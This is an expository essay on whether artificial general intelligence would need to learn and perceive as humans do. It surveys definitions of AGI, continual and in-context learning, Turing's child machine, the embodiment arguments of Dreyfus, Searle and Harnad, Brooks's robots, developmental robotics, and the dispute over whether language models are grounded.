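# Whether Artificial General Intelligence Would Learn and Perceive as Humans Do, and What That Means for Its Potential

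## What learning and observing like a human would mean for a machine

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches people across the range of cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) far exceeds the best people at nearly all of them. Alan Turing suggested in 1950 that a machine might learn as a child does, and researchers have disagreed ever since about how much of human learning AGI and ASI would need. People can learn from little experience. They learn by watching and acting, both through a body, and they keep learning all their lives.

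A toddler can learn about a new toy, such as a box with a lever that opens the lid, in several ways. The child may pull at every part of it, watch an older child and copy what they do, follow a parent's instructions, or imagine other uses for the box. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) describes these as learning through action, observation, communication and imagination. A machine could have some of these abilities without the others.

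The child may need only a few pulls to connect the lever with the lid. Sample efficiency measures how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill, whatever the source of that experience.

Learning from observation means building a model of the world by predicting what one sees, hears or reads, without acting on it. Infants learn a great deal this way before they can do much else. At six months they can distinguish individual human faces and individual monkey faces, but by nine months they have specialised in human faces and lost sensitivity to differences between monkey faces. A machine can learn from observation by hiding part of a text, image or recording, predicting the hidden part from the rest, and adjusting its network to reduce the error. The examples stay the same whatever the learner predicts, so the method scales easily to huge collections of data. Causes are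 hard to identify by observation alone, though. If a lid opens when an older brother pulls a lever, and he always shouts as he pulls it, a child who only watches cannot tell whether the lever or the shout opens the lid.

Learning from action solves that problem, since the child can pull the lever in silence. The learner tries things and uses the consequences to improve. Infants learn to walk this way. They roll and crawl before they take a few wobbling steps, and they do not begin by imitating adults. In the machine version, reinforcement learning, the system follows a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where each r is the reward at one step and γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The learner's own choices affect what it sees next. As Dupoux and colleagues point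 out, this kind of learning usually takes a very large number of attempts.

Embodiment means having a body, physical or simulated, through which a system senses and acts. The toddler, for example, feels the lever resist and leans over to look under the lid. A system can learn from the results of its actions without a body, as a chess program does when it improves by playing against itself.

A child who has learned to use a lever still remembers it the next morning. The machine counterpart is continual learning, which means continuing to add skills and knowledge after release without losing earlier ones. Keeping the earlier ones is the hard part for neural networks, which are prone to catastrophic forgetting, a sudden loss of old abilities when training moves on to new material.

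Being told and imagining don't need separate entries. Following an instruction combines hearing with acting, and daydreaming about the box uses a world model, which is an internal model that predicts how a situation will change. Dupoux and colleagues propose an architecture that builds both abilities from observation and action, with a third part that decides when to switch between observing and acting.

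### How a language model learns

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text and is usually trained further to follow instructions and carry out tasks. The network consists of layers of simple connected units. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the standard account of training, in which each connection has a strength, or weight, and when the network makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance. The model stores what it learns in these weights.

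In pretraining, the first stage, the network works through an enormous body of text and predicts each next piece. This is learning from observation, although most of what the network observes is people telling each other things. Developers then train the model further, often by having people judge its answers and using reinforcement learning to make the preferred kind more likely. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, capability gains during 2025 came increasingly from this later training and from extra computation at the time of use, whereas earlier gains had come largely from bigger models, more data and more computing power in pretraining. Dupoux and colleagues contrast this sequence with childhood. A toddler moves between watching and trying from one minute to the next, while a language model goes through one long phase of observation and then a separate phase of action,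 and engineers decide when each begins and ends.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* uses an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, to show how AI models are usually developed and released. Its makers train it on code up to a certain date, freeze its weights, evaluate it for safety and capability, and release it. People then use the same frozen model for months. Telling it that it did a good job does not change its weights, as *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the AI news outlet Transformer, explains.

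A released model can still adapt within a session by using its context, which is the text available to it at the time, including the instructions, the conversation so far and any documents the user has supplied. Someone can explain the rules of an invented card game, and the model will play it. Researchers call this in-context learning, and by itself it lasts only as long as the session. *Are we in a continual learning overhang*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, compares this limitation to anterograde amnesia, in which a patient keeps old memories but cannot form new ones. The model has a vast store of knowledge in its weights and room for hundreds of pages in its context, but it cannot transfer what is in its context to its weights.

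Dupoux and colleagues conclude that AI models learn essentially nothing once they are in use. That is a fair description of the weights but too strong for the whole system, because the software around a model, its harness, can save notes from one session and supply them in the next. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) gave frozen models this kind of memory. After each simulated conversation with a bank customer, the model was told only whether it had been right or wrong, and it wrote down a short rule for next time. One model's success rate rose to 1.6 times its rate without the memory. The researchers work for the company that makes the memory software, and the model met the same tasks four times, which favours note-taking. Still, the system learned after release through its saved notes, while the network stayed the same.

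### Two ways to define AGI

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term AGI to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who used it for systems that rival the human brain and could serve in almost any operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, coined it again in 2001 for a book that Ben Goertzel was editing. The book's definition also required that the system be able to learn to solve problems it did not know about when it was created. The two main ways of defining AGI today differ over how much weight to give this requirement.

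One way to define AGI is by what a system can do. OpenAI's charter, as quoted in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025), requires AI that can "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Google DeepMind's 2023 Levels of AGI framework has finer gradations, which *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) lists: a "Competent" general system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks, an "Expert" one at the 90th, a "Virtuoso" at the 99th, and a "Superhuman" one above everyone. Physical skills increase a system's generality under this framework, but *Defining AI Agents* (2026) notes that they are not required for it.

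On a pure capability definition, a machine with frozen weights and no body, trained on a trillion words, would count as AGI if it could do the tasks. Whether any machine could do them all without learning as well as a person does is then a factual question. Many capability definitions partly settle it by including learning among the tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes a well-educated adult as the standard and divides cognition into ten parts worth 10% each, based on a century of research on human ability tests. It leaves out touch and motor skill. One of the ten parts is the capacity to store new long-term memories. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in 2025, scored zero on this part and 57% overall. A system with the same zero and full marks on the other nine parts would score 90%. Burnell and colleagues also make learning one of ten faculties, and they include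 learning by watching others, by reward and by practice among the kinds an AGI should be able to use.

The other way is to define AGI by how well a system learns new things. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) describes the change as a move from "can it do X" to "can it learn to do X". The best-known defender of this definition, the AI researcher François Chollet, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce almost any amount of it with enough training data or built-in knowledge. Chess is the standard example. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have used a general ability to learn, which would also help with many other things. A chess program may have no such ability, because the intelligence behind its play is that of the people who wrote it.

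Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill over a range of tasks, taking into account what was built into the system, how much experience it received, and how far the tasks depart from that experience. Two systems that reach the same skill can score very differently if one needed a thousand times more practice. The ARC Prize Foundation's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, which accompanies a test that counts the moves a player needs in an unfamiliar game, opens by stating that AGI arrives "when a system can learn like a human". If we accept that definition, AGI requires human-level learning by definition, and there is no need to investigate whether it does.

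Whether a system counts as AGI can depend on the definition used. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against several families of definition. Performance definitions supported the claim, while definitions based on learning efficiency or on ability tests like those of Hendrycks and colleagues did not. Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone and used evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the verdicts on particular systems are out of date. The definitions still disagree because task performance and learning efficiency are different quantities, and a higher score on one does not guarantee a higher score on the other.

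This is less of a problem for ASI. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) traces the idea from the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 of an ultraintelligent machine that would surpass people in every intellectual activity, to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who revived it in 2014 as superintelligence. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) sets an especially demanding standard. Its ASI would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and would finish perhaps ten times sooner. A system that is superhuman at only one thing, such as the Go program AlphaGo, does not qualify. All of these definitions measure achievement, so a system could meet them however it had learned.

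### The same process or the same result

"Learning like a human" can mean learning by the process people use, with curiosity, play, a body and perhaps sleep. It can also mean getting the same result, even by a different process. A homing pigeon can find its loft from more than 100 kilometres away, and so can a driver with a satellite receiver, though the receiver works very differently from the pigeon's brain. For learning, the result to compare could be the final skill or the amount of experience needed to acquire it.

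Chollet's definition concerns how much experience a system needs to learn. A machine that mastered unfamiliar games with as little experience as people need would satisfy it, even if nothing inside it resembled a brain. Burnell and colleagues state that they assess what a system accomplishes and do not prescribe how it must work, partly because some features of human cognition may be irrelevant to machines.

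There are still reasons to care about process. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* argues that performance definitions give engineers no guidance on what to build. The chess example suggests a stronger reason. People infer a great deal from one another's skills because they know roughly how people acquire them. These inferences fail for a machine that acquired a skill differently, so its success at one task is weaker evidence of how it will do at the next. That is a reason to test machines more widely and on newer problems, but it does not show that only the human process can produce general ability.

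Comparisons also have to match like with like. Genewein and colleagues insist that a learning algorithm should be compared with another learning algorithm, and a trained model with something that has had the same training. Comparing a released language model with a newborn breaks this rule. The model's training run is the better counterpart of a childhood, and the released model, with its context and its notes, is closer to an adult on the first day of a new job.

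### Necessary, sufficient, or merely likely

Much of the argument about human-like learning confuses three questions: whether a system needs it to be AGI, whether having it is enough to make a system AGI, and whether the AGI that people build will have it.

Researchers often claim that advanced intelligence requires particular human traits. Yuan and Chua (2026), in *Situation Perception*, start from the way an infant discovers that objects persist and that causes have effects, and argue that superintelligence depends on a similar capacity to simulate possible situations and act within them. Pothos and Widdows (2025), in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, list embodiment and self-awareness among the essential ingredients of the highest human achievements, such as symphonies and complex scientific theories. But humans are the only known example of general intelligence, and they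 have all these traits at once, along with others irrelevant to intelligence, so the human example alone can't show which traits are necessary. Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, proposes that a property is necessary only if a system without it could not become competent across some substantial class of domains. This test is sound, but its results depend on how general intelligence is defined, and Bakshi's definition already includes Chollet's emphasis on efficient learning.

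A single counterexample would disprove the claim that high intellectual achievement requires a body, and partial counterexamples already exist. In 2026 OpenAI used AI to construct a proof that solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time. The AI did this without a body, which weighs against Pothos and Widdows on mathematics but proves little about experimental science or physical work such as repairing a boiler.

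Whether these five abilities are sufficient for general intelligence gets less attention than whether they are necessary, but the evidence against sufficiency is better. Chimpanzees and crows learn through their bodies, by watching and acting, and retain what they learn. New Caledonian crows make hooked tools to catch insects. Pothos and Widdows themselves say that other animals meet every requirement for the greatest human achievements except complex language, yet no other animal does science. A toddler also has all five abilities but could not match a median adult on most cognitive tasks. The adult differs in having years of experience and an education, which gives access to what other people have found out. Language models start with an enormous amount of that knowledge.

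Whether AGI will learn as people do depends on engineering and money, and the answer could differ from one ability to the next. Developers may leave out an ability they know how to build. For example, updating the weights of a released model requires training equipment, risks catastrophic forgetting and, as Tablan and colleagues point out, calls for a new round of safety evaluation each time. Transformer adds that a model which learned from every conversation would also learn from users who set out to make it racist. Developers may also add abilities that general intelligence doesn't require. A company that wants to sell a machine for housework will give it arms, whether or not general intelligence requires a body.

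## 1950 to 2010: the child machine and the case for a body

Turing's proposal to educate a machine like a child began as a way to save labour. Turing (1950) asked what it would take to build a computer that could pass for a person in typed conversation, now called the Turing test. He guessed that the program would need at most about a billion binary digits of storage. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty programmers working at that rate could finish in fifty years (60 × 1,000 × 365 × 50 is about 1.1 billion) if they discarded none of their work. For a faster method, he suggested writing a program for a child's mind and teaching it the rest.

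Turing hoped that a newborn's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets, so that something like it would be easy to program. The experimenter would build one child machine, see how well it learned, then change it and try again. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. It should be faster than evolution because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can choose a change that is likely to fix it, while evolution relies on chance mutations.

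Turing described teaching the machine by a simple form of reinforcement learning, with one signal for reward and another for punishment. He also saw that such signals convey little information. If each signal means only yes or no, identifying one letter of the alphabet can take five signals, and a thirty-letter line of verse can take 150. A child who had to learn a whole poem this way, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be hit many times. The pupil therefore needs another channel, such as a language in which the teacher can give orders and state facts.

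Turing did not think the pupil needed much of a body. It would have no legs and might have no eyes, but he pointed to Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind and still received an education because she and her teacher could communicate in both directions. But Keller could touch, smell and walk about, and her teacher spelled words into one of her hands while the other felt the things they named. Her education shows that a learner can do without sight and hearing, but it doesn't show that one can do without a body.

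Turing's 1950 paper ends by suggesting two ways to begin. Researchers could start with a very abstract activity such as chess, or they could give the machine the best available sense organs and teach it English as one teaches a child, by pointing at things and naming them. Turing didn't know which was right and thought researchers should try both.

He had discussed the choice more fully in *Intelligent Machinery*, his 1948 report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, where he imagined replacing a man part by part with cameras, microphones, wheels and motors. Such a machine would have to roam the countryside to learn for itself, which would endanger the public, and it would still know nothing of food, sex or sport. He preferred to see what a brain could do more or less without a body, and listed five fields to try: games, learning languages, translation, cryptography and mathematics.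 Games and cryptography suited the purpose best because they need little contact with the outside world. Learning languages would be the most impressive achievement, but he thought it depended too much on senses and movement to be feasible. The later success of language models makes that last judgement look wrong, or at least much too strong.

For decades most researchers took the abstract route, writing programs that proved theorems, played draughts and answered questions about short stories. In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. The case for a body developed largely as a criticism of this abstract approach.

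### Three philosophical arguments

Hubert Dreyfus made the most ambitious claim in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), where he argued that higher forms of intelligence, such as logic and chess, depend on lower forms that people have only because they have bodies.

Dreyfus argued that people do not recognise things by ticking off a list of features, because how a feature looks depends on what they take the whole to be. The same haze on an apple looks like dust if you think the apple is wax and like moisture if you think it is fresh. Someone who reaches for water and gets a mouthful of milk at first tastes neither, until the right guess makes sense of the taste. Dreyfus held that such guesses come from already being in a situation, in this case a meal, with a body ready to act. A digital computer has to take in each piece of information explicitly or not at all, and assemble the whole from the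 pieces. He concluded that no computer running hand-written rules of thumb could match human pattern recognition, even if it had wheels and mechanical arms.

If this were sound, it would limit what a machine without a body could do, so AGI without a body would be impossible on any definition. Dreyfus had some evidence, since the machines of the time handled logic well and ordinary perception badly. Speech recognisers could distinguish 20 to 100 sound patterns, but beyond that the categories crowded together and the machines became unreliable. He thought further progress on a general dictation machine was unlikely.

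Dictation software can now transcribe speakers it wasn't trained on. Its neural networks learn from recordings how the surrounding sounds and words change the interpretation of each sound, the kind of dependence on context that Dreyfus said a computer couldn't manage. He was right that hand-written rules would fail at this, but the software needed only a way to learn, not a body. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert (1968) mocked a weaker part of his case, the idea that a computer-controlled arm could not be expected to move fast enough for ping-pong. Twenty years later Russell Andersson, an engineer at Bell Labs, had built an arm that played the game.

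A later version of the argument has held up better. In *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, Dreyfus (2007) describes what philosophers call skilled coping, the way a practised person acts without consulting rules or a mental description of the scene. To someone who knows a city well, a junction looks like the place to turn left, because experience has changed how the city looks to them and what they feel drawn to do there. Dreyfus drew on the philosophers Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, and applied the idea to the problem of how an AI program with millions of stored facts can tell which ones matter now. Marvin Minsky, who ran MIT's AI laboratory, had suggested grouping facts under typical situations, such as a birthday party. But the program must first recognise that it is at a birthday party. For that it needs further facts about recognising parties, then a way to tell that those facts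 are relevant, and so on without end.

The regress is a real problem for a system that looks up explicit descriptions, and people may well escape it through skilled coping. But nothing in the description of human skill rules out that a machine could escape it in another way, for instance by learning from a great many examples what tends to matter in each setting.

John Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, argued against a different claim, that running the right program is enough for understanding. He imagined himself, knowing no Chinese, locked in a room with piles of Chinese writing and a book of rules in English for matching some shapes with others. When people outside pass in stories and questions in Chinese, he follows the rules and passes back answers as good as a native speaker's, without understanding a word. A computer running the same program does only what he does in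 the room, so running the program cannot be enough for understanding.

Some researchers at Yale replied that the computer needed a body, and that it would understand if it were put inside a robot with a camera and limbs. Searle answered by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols that reach him come from the camera, and some that he sends out move the arms and legs, but he doesn't know this and still only matches symbols by their shapes. He concluded that the senses and limbs add no understanding.

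The answer depends on how one treats another objection, that the man is only part of the system and the whole system understands. Searle responded by having the man memorise the rules and do everything in his head. Nothing in the system then lies outside him, and he still knows no Chinese. Critics reply that a system can have mental states that the person carrying out its steps is unaware of. The robot case depends on the same disagreement. The man inside does not see what is in front of the camera, but the Yale researchers were asking whether the robot does.

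If Searle was right, no program produces understanding merely by running, with or without a body. His argument doesn't limit what a machine could do, because he stipulates that the room's answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's. A system could therefore meet a capability definition of AGI without understanding anything in Searle's sense. Searle did think some machines could think, since he counted brains as machines, and he allowed that something made of different materials might understand if it had the same causal powers as a brain.

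The psychologist Stevan Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, accepted that shuffling symbols was not enough but thought the senses could supply what was missing. His example is a person trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every definition leads only to more unknown characters, so the person never learns what any of them mean. The task is very hard for someone who already speaks another language, though codebreakers manage something similar by relying on their own language and their knowledge of the world. Harnad thought it was impossible for someone with no first language, even with all of Chinese literature added to the dictionary, because that would only supply more symbols.

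He proposed to connect a basic stock of words to the senses and define the rest from those:

1. The system keeps internal copies of the patterns that objects produce on its sensors, such as the many shapes a horse casts on an eye.
2. A neural network receives these copies along with feedback on the right names, and learns which features separate horses from mules, donkeys and everything else that someone might confuse with them. It learns stripes the same way.
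3. The system can now take in a new word by description alone: a zebra is a horse with stripes. Someone who knew horses and stripes but had never seen a zebra could recognise one at first sight.

The steps above need a sensor and a source of names but no limbs, which is less of a body than people often suppose. Harnad set motor skills aside, although he expected them to matter as much as the senses. He added in a footnote that grounding is strictly a problem for those who want to model the mind. AI researchers would have no reason to demand that symbols mean anything to the machine if ungrounded symbols could produce all the performance they want. Harnad suspected that grounding would improve performance anyway, especially in robotics and machine vision. In the 2020s, researchers disputed whether language models had got round the problem.

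### Moravec's paradox and Brooks's robots

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers perform at adult level at draughts or on intelligence tests, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old. This became known as Moravec's paradox. He attributed it to evolution, which had hundreds of millions of years to perfect seeing and moving. People do these things so easily that they don't notice how much processing is involved. Abstract reasoning is recent, and it feels hard because human brains are not especially good at it.

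If anything, Moravec's paradox counts against the argument that intelligence needs a body, though people sometimes cite it in support. Machines became good at some kinds of abstract reasoning while they could barely see or walk, which would have been impossible if that reasoning depended on seeing and walking. The paradox does explain why robots might lag far behind programs, a gap Moravec expected faster computers to close.

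Rodney Brooks, who led the mobile robot group at MIT, drew a bolder conclusion from the same history. *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990) dates single cells to about 3.5 billion years ago, insects to 450 million, people in roughly their present form to 2.5 million, and writing to less than 5,000. Brooks reasoned that because language and expert knowledge came so late and so fast, they must be fairly simple once a creature can sense its surroundings and move around in them. He considered the opposite reading, that symbols were the great invention and engineers could start from there, but rejected it because robots that planned with symbols performed worse than robots that didn't. That comparison was fair evidence about robots, but the dates are weak evidence about intelligence in general, because the order in which evolution produced two abilities doesn't show that engineers must follow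 it, and Brooks had no robot that had progressed from walking to reasoning.

A typical robot of the time used its sensors to build a description of the room, worked out a plan from it and then carried out the plan. If someone moved a chair in the meantime, the plan was out of date. Brooks proposed using no description, on the principle that "the world is its own best model". The world is always current and complete, so the robot only has to look at the right things often enough. He built the control system of his first robot, Allen, in layers, each of which connected sensing directly to movement.

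The bottom layer kept Allen from hitting things. It treated each sonar echo as a push away from its source, with a strength inversely proportional to the square of the distance. Allen added up the pushes and moved in the resulting direction if the total was large enough. With a wall one metre ahead and a box two metres to the left, the wall would push it backwards with a strength of 1 and the box would push it to the right with a strength of ¼, so it would back away and drift a little to the right. A separate reflex stopped it if something was directly in front of it as it rolled forward. With only this layer, Allen sat in the middle of a room until someone approached, then scurried away.

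Brooks then added a layer that made the robot wander. About every ten seconds, this layer chose a random direction, added it to the pushes from nearby obstacles, and sent the result to the motors in place of the bottom layer's command. Brooks calls this replacement suppression. The stopping reflex kept working as before.

The top layer made Allen explore by using the sonar to find a distant spot and producing a heading towards it. This heading suppressed the random one from the wandering layer. Allen still steered away from obstacles, which often took it off course, so the top layer tracked the robot's actual movement from its wheels and sent corrections. Allen would cross a room towards a far corner, avoiding people on the way, although no part of it held a map of the room or a plan for crossing it.

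A later robot, Herbert, went into people's offices and took empty drink cans from their desks. Its parts did not send each other messages. The part that spotted cans steered the robot until its arm was in line with one, and the arm began to search when it detected that the wheels had stopped. The hand closed whenever something broke a beam of light between its fingers. If a person put a can into the hand, Herbert gripped it and drew back its arm, as it did when it found a can on its own.

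These machines showed that a robot can cope with a cluttered, changing place without an internal description of it. But the world can serve as a model only of what the sensors can reach at that moment. When Brooks's group wanted a robot, Toto, to return to places it could no longer see, they gave it a map made of linked landmarks. Similarly, someone designing a bridge can't look at it, because it doesn't exist yet. Getting from Herbert to human-level thought would take something like a world model, and Brooks's slogan offers no replacement for one.

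The robots also learned very little. Engineers wrote and debugged each layer by hand. Dreyfus welcomed Brooks's rejection of internal descriptions but compared the robots to ants, because they responded to a fixed set of features that their designers had chosen. The problems Brooks listed as unsolved included how to construct new behaviours automatically and how to get more than about a dozen behaviours to work together. The robots had bodies and senses, but they were not child machines in Turing's sense because nobody could teach them.

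### The kitten that walked and the kitten that rode

Animal experiments had already provided evidence that acting matters for learning. In 1963 the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein published an experiment designed to separate the effects of moving oneself from those of being moved. They raised ten pairs of kittens mostly in darkness. For three hours a day, each pair went into a lit drum with striped walls, where a bar turned on a central post. One kitten walked in a harness at one end of the bar. The other sat in a basket at the opposite end, and linkages copied the walker's movements to the basket. Both kittens therefore saw the stripes go by in much the same way, but only the walker caused the motion.

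After about 30 hours in the drum, the kittens that had walked behaved normally. They blinked at approaching objects and stretched out their paws when an experimenter lowered them towards a table. They also avoided the deep side of a visual cliff, a sheet of glass with a surface just beneath one half and a drop beneath the other. The kittens that had ridden did none of this reliably, and went to the deep side about as often as the shallow one. They recovered within days once they could run freely in the light.

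So a kitten had to see how its own movements changed its view, and not just see the world move, to learn to guide those movements by sight. A machine that learns only by observation never sees the effects of its own movements, so it would be expected to have trouble with the same kind of task.

Every test required a movement in response, so the experiment does not show that the riders had failed to learn about what they saw. The comparison is also flawed, because the riders could move their legs inside the basket without changing what they saw. They may have learned that their own movements had no effect on the view, which is worse than learning nothing. A system that has never had legs would not be in that position. Finally, the result concerns steering a body, and Held and Hein offered no evidence that a learner needs to walk to understand arithmetic or a story.

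### Robots raised like infants

In 1993 Brooks, who had been building insect-like robots, began work with his group at MIT on Cog, a humanoid robot with a head, a torso and two arms but no legs. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, who joined the project, wrote in 1994 that Cog would be able to speak, handle objects using its eyes to guide it, and explore for itself, among other things. The group hoped that a robot with a roughly human body and human company could acquire abilities in something like the order a baby does.

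Cog did learn how far to turn its eyes to bring an object to the centre of its view. It then used that skill to teach itself to point. It looked at a target, swung its arm out, saw where its hand had ended up and used the error to correct its next attempt. In work from 2003, Giorgio Metta and Paul Fitzpatrick had it poke objects on a table. The sudden movement helped Cog tell the object from the background, which is hard to do from a still picture. After many pokes, Cog had learned that a toy car rolls along its length while a bottle rolls sideways.

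By 2007 Cog was in a museum. Dreyfus wrote that it had achieved none of its goals, and accused its makers of assuming that human intelligence is insect intelligence with more added. He quoted his brother's comparison with a monkey that climbs a tree and reports progress towards the moon. Dennett replied that the project had been short of graduate students, and that work on every goal was advancing, but more slowly than planned. Dreyfus didn't believe this, arguing that students wouldn't have left a project that was making progress. That is a poor argument, since students leave for many reasons. The poking experiments were also a modest start on handling objects by sight. But Cog never came close to conversation or to a toddler's general competence, and ten years is long enough for that to count against the plan.

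Other groups tried to reproduce one infant behavior rather than a whole childhood. Babies wave their arms for months before they can reach accurately, and roboticists copied this as motor babbling. The robot sends random commands to its motors and records where its hand goes each time. To reach for a cup, it finds the recorded command that brought its hand nearest to the cup's position and adjusts from there. Programmers don't have to specify the geometry of the arm, and if the arm bends or the camera slips, the robot can babble again to update its records. In 2006 Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson refined the idea with a four-legged robot that chose movements that would help it work out its own shape. When they removed part of a leg, the robot revised its model of its body and found a new way to walk.

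Random babbling does not scale to arms with many joints, so a robot has to choose what to try. If each joint has ten possible positions, an arm with two joints has 100 combinations, and an arm with seven has 10 million. Trying all 10 million at one per second would take nearly four months without a break, and the robot would learn only where its hand goes and nothing about objects.

An obvious rule is to make it curious, by rewarding it for whatever it predicts badly. That rule has a hole in it. A robot in front of a television tuned to static will never predict the next pattern of dots, so it will sit there forever. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist, proposed in 1991 that the reward should come from improvement in prediction, and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan, then at Sony's laboratory in Paris, built robots on this principle in the 2000s. In its simplest form, the reward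 for an activity at time t is

LP(t) = ē(t − τ) − ē(t)

where LP stands for learning progress, ē is the average prediction error over the robot's recent tries at that activity, and τ is how far back the comparison goes. The reward is high when errors are falling quickly. It is zero when they have stopped falling, whether because the robot has mastered the activity or because there is nothing in it to learn.

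Suppose a robot can either squeeze a toy that squeaks higher when squeezed harder, or watch static. It tries each activity in sets of ten and records its average error for each set on a scale from 0 to 1. The numbers are invented.

| Set of ten tries | Toy: error | Toy: progress | Static: error | Static: progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | – | 0.90 | – |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0 |
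| 4 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |

A robot rewarded for error would choose the static every time, since its error of 0.90 is higher than any the toy produces. A robot rewarded for progress would choose the toy until the fifth set, when it has learned all it can about the squeak, and then look for something else. Real static would vary, and its average error might drop from 0.91 to 0.89 by chance, which would look like progress of 0.02. This is why the robot averages over many tries and still picks an activity at random now and then.

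Oudeyer and Kaplan, with Verena Hafner, tried this on a Sony robot dog. They put it on a baby's play mat with a toy it could bite and a hanging toy it could hit. It could turn its head, swing a paw or bite, and simple sensors detected whether it saw an object, had something in its mouth or had set the hanging toy swinging. The software sorted its experience into kinds of situation by itself and kept a separate record of progress for each. At first the dog moved at random. Then it spent periods doing mostly one thing, such as turning its head. Later it bit and hit in the direction of the toys without matching the action to the toy, and finally it bit the first toy and hit the hanging one. It received no specific reward for either. The activities emerged in this order because the dog was rewarded for progress, and the easier ones stopped producing reward as it mastered them.

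This goes a small way toward answering Turing's complaint about rewards, because the learner produces its own signal at each step and the teacher no longer has to supply every one. Robots of this kind had got little further by 2010. They had learned to look, to point and reach, to recover from damage, and to tell a few toys apart by what they could do with them, which is far less than a healthy one-year-old can do.

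Part of the trouble was practical. Robots run no faster than real time, and they wear out. A session might last hours, whereas a baby who is awake ten hours a day gets more than 3,600 hours of practice in a year. What a robot learned was also tied to its own motors and sensors, so the next laboratory had to start over. A European project tried to fix this with iCub, a robot the size of a small child, whose design it published for others to copy. But laboratories that built the same robot would still have had to pool what their robots learned.

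The learning methods were the bigger obstacle. The robot dog could make progress because its designers had reduced its world to a few actions and a few sensor readings. Their prediction methods would have found hardly any pattern in raw camera images and sound. Weak learning methods also limit curiosity, because a reward for learning progress steers a robot towards what it can already learn, which in 2010 was very little for a robot with a camera and an arm. If a robot cannot find the regularities in speech, a person talking produces the same flat line of errors as the static in the table, and the robot turns away from both.

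## 2018 to 2026: language models without bodies and the dispute over grounding

Robots had learned little by 2010, and the next big advance came from systems without bodies. In 2018 OpenAI trained a network called GPT to predict the next word in about 7,000 unpublished books. After a little further training on each task, it beat the best earlier systems on nine of twelve language tests. GPT-3, released in 2020, could translate a sentence or answer a question after seeing only a few examples in its prompt.

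This was the wrong order for anyone who thought that intelligence needs a body. Brooks had expected language to follow sensing and movement, and Dreyfus had tied the ability to tell what matters in a situation to having a body. In the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big," a reader knows that "it" is the trophy, and that changing "big" to "small" would make it the suitcase. Grammar doesn't help, so the answer seems to depend on knowing what happens when you put one thing inside another. The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed sentences like this in 2011 as a test of common sense. In a 2016 contest the best program did little better than guessing, but by 2019 language models with no experience of handling objects were getting about nine in ten of the original sentences right. Their scores fell on a new set without word associations that gave away the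 answer, though they stayed well above chance.

### The octopus and the five levels

In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that people were misreading this success. They distinguished the form of language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file, from its meaning, which they defined as the link between form and what a speaker intends to communicate. They held that a system trained only on form cannot learn that link.

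Their illustration has two castaways, A and B, who live on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen anything on land, but it is brilliant at finding patterns, and in time it can predict how B will reply to A. It then cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It handles small talk well, but then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how B got on with building one. The octopus does not know what a coconut is, though it may get away with congratulating A on the invention. When an angry bear chases A, who has only some sticks and asks how to use them for defence, the octopus's pretence fails because it cannot help.

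The prediction that the octopus would fail has not held up well for language models. Bender and Koller tried the bear message on GPT-2, a model from 2019, and its replies were useless. But Coelho Mollo and Millière point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) that later models give plausible answers about coconut catapults. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges chat for five minutes with a person and a program at once. The judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to play a particular character. In fairness to Bender and Koller, their octopus overheard only two people, while a language model is trained on a large part of the web, where many people have described catapults and bears. Developers also train chatbots on people's judgements of their answers, which goes beyond form alone.

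Bender and Koller also claimed that the octopus's messages would mean nothing even if A never realized the octopus was sending them. Most of the philosophical dispute has been about this claim, which no conversation can refute.

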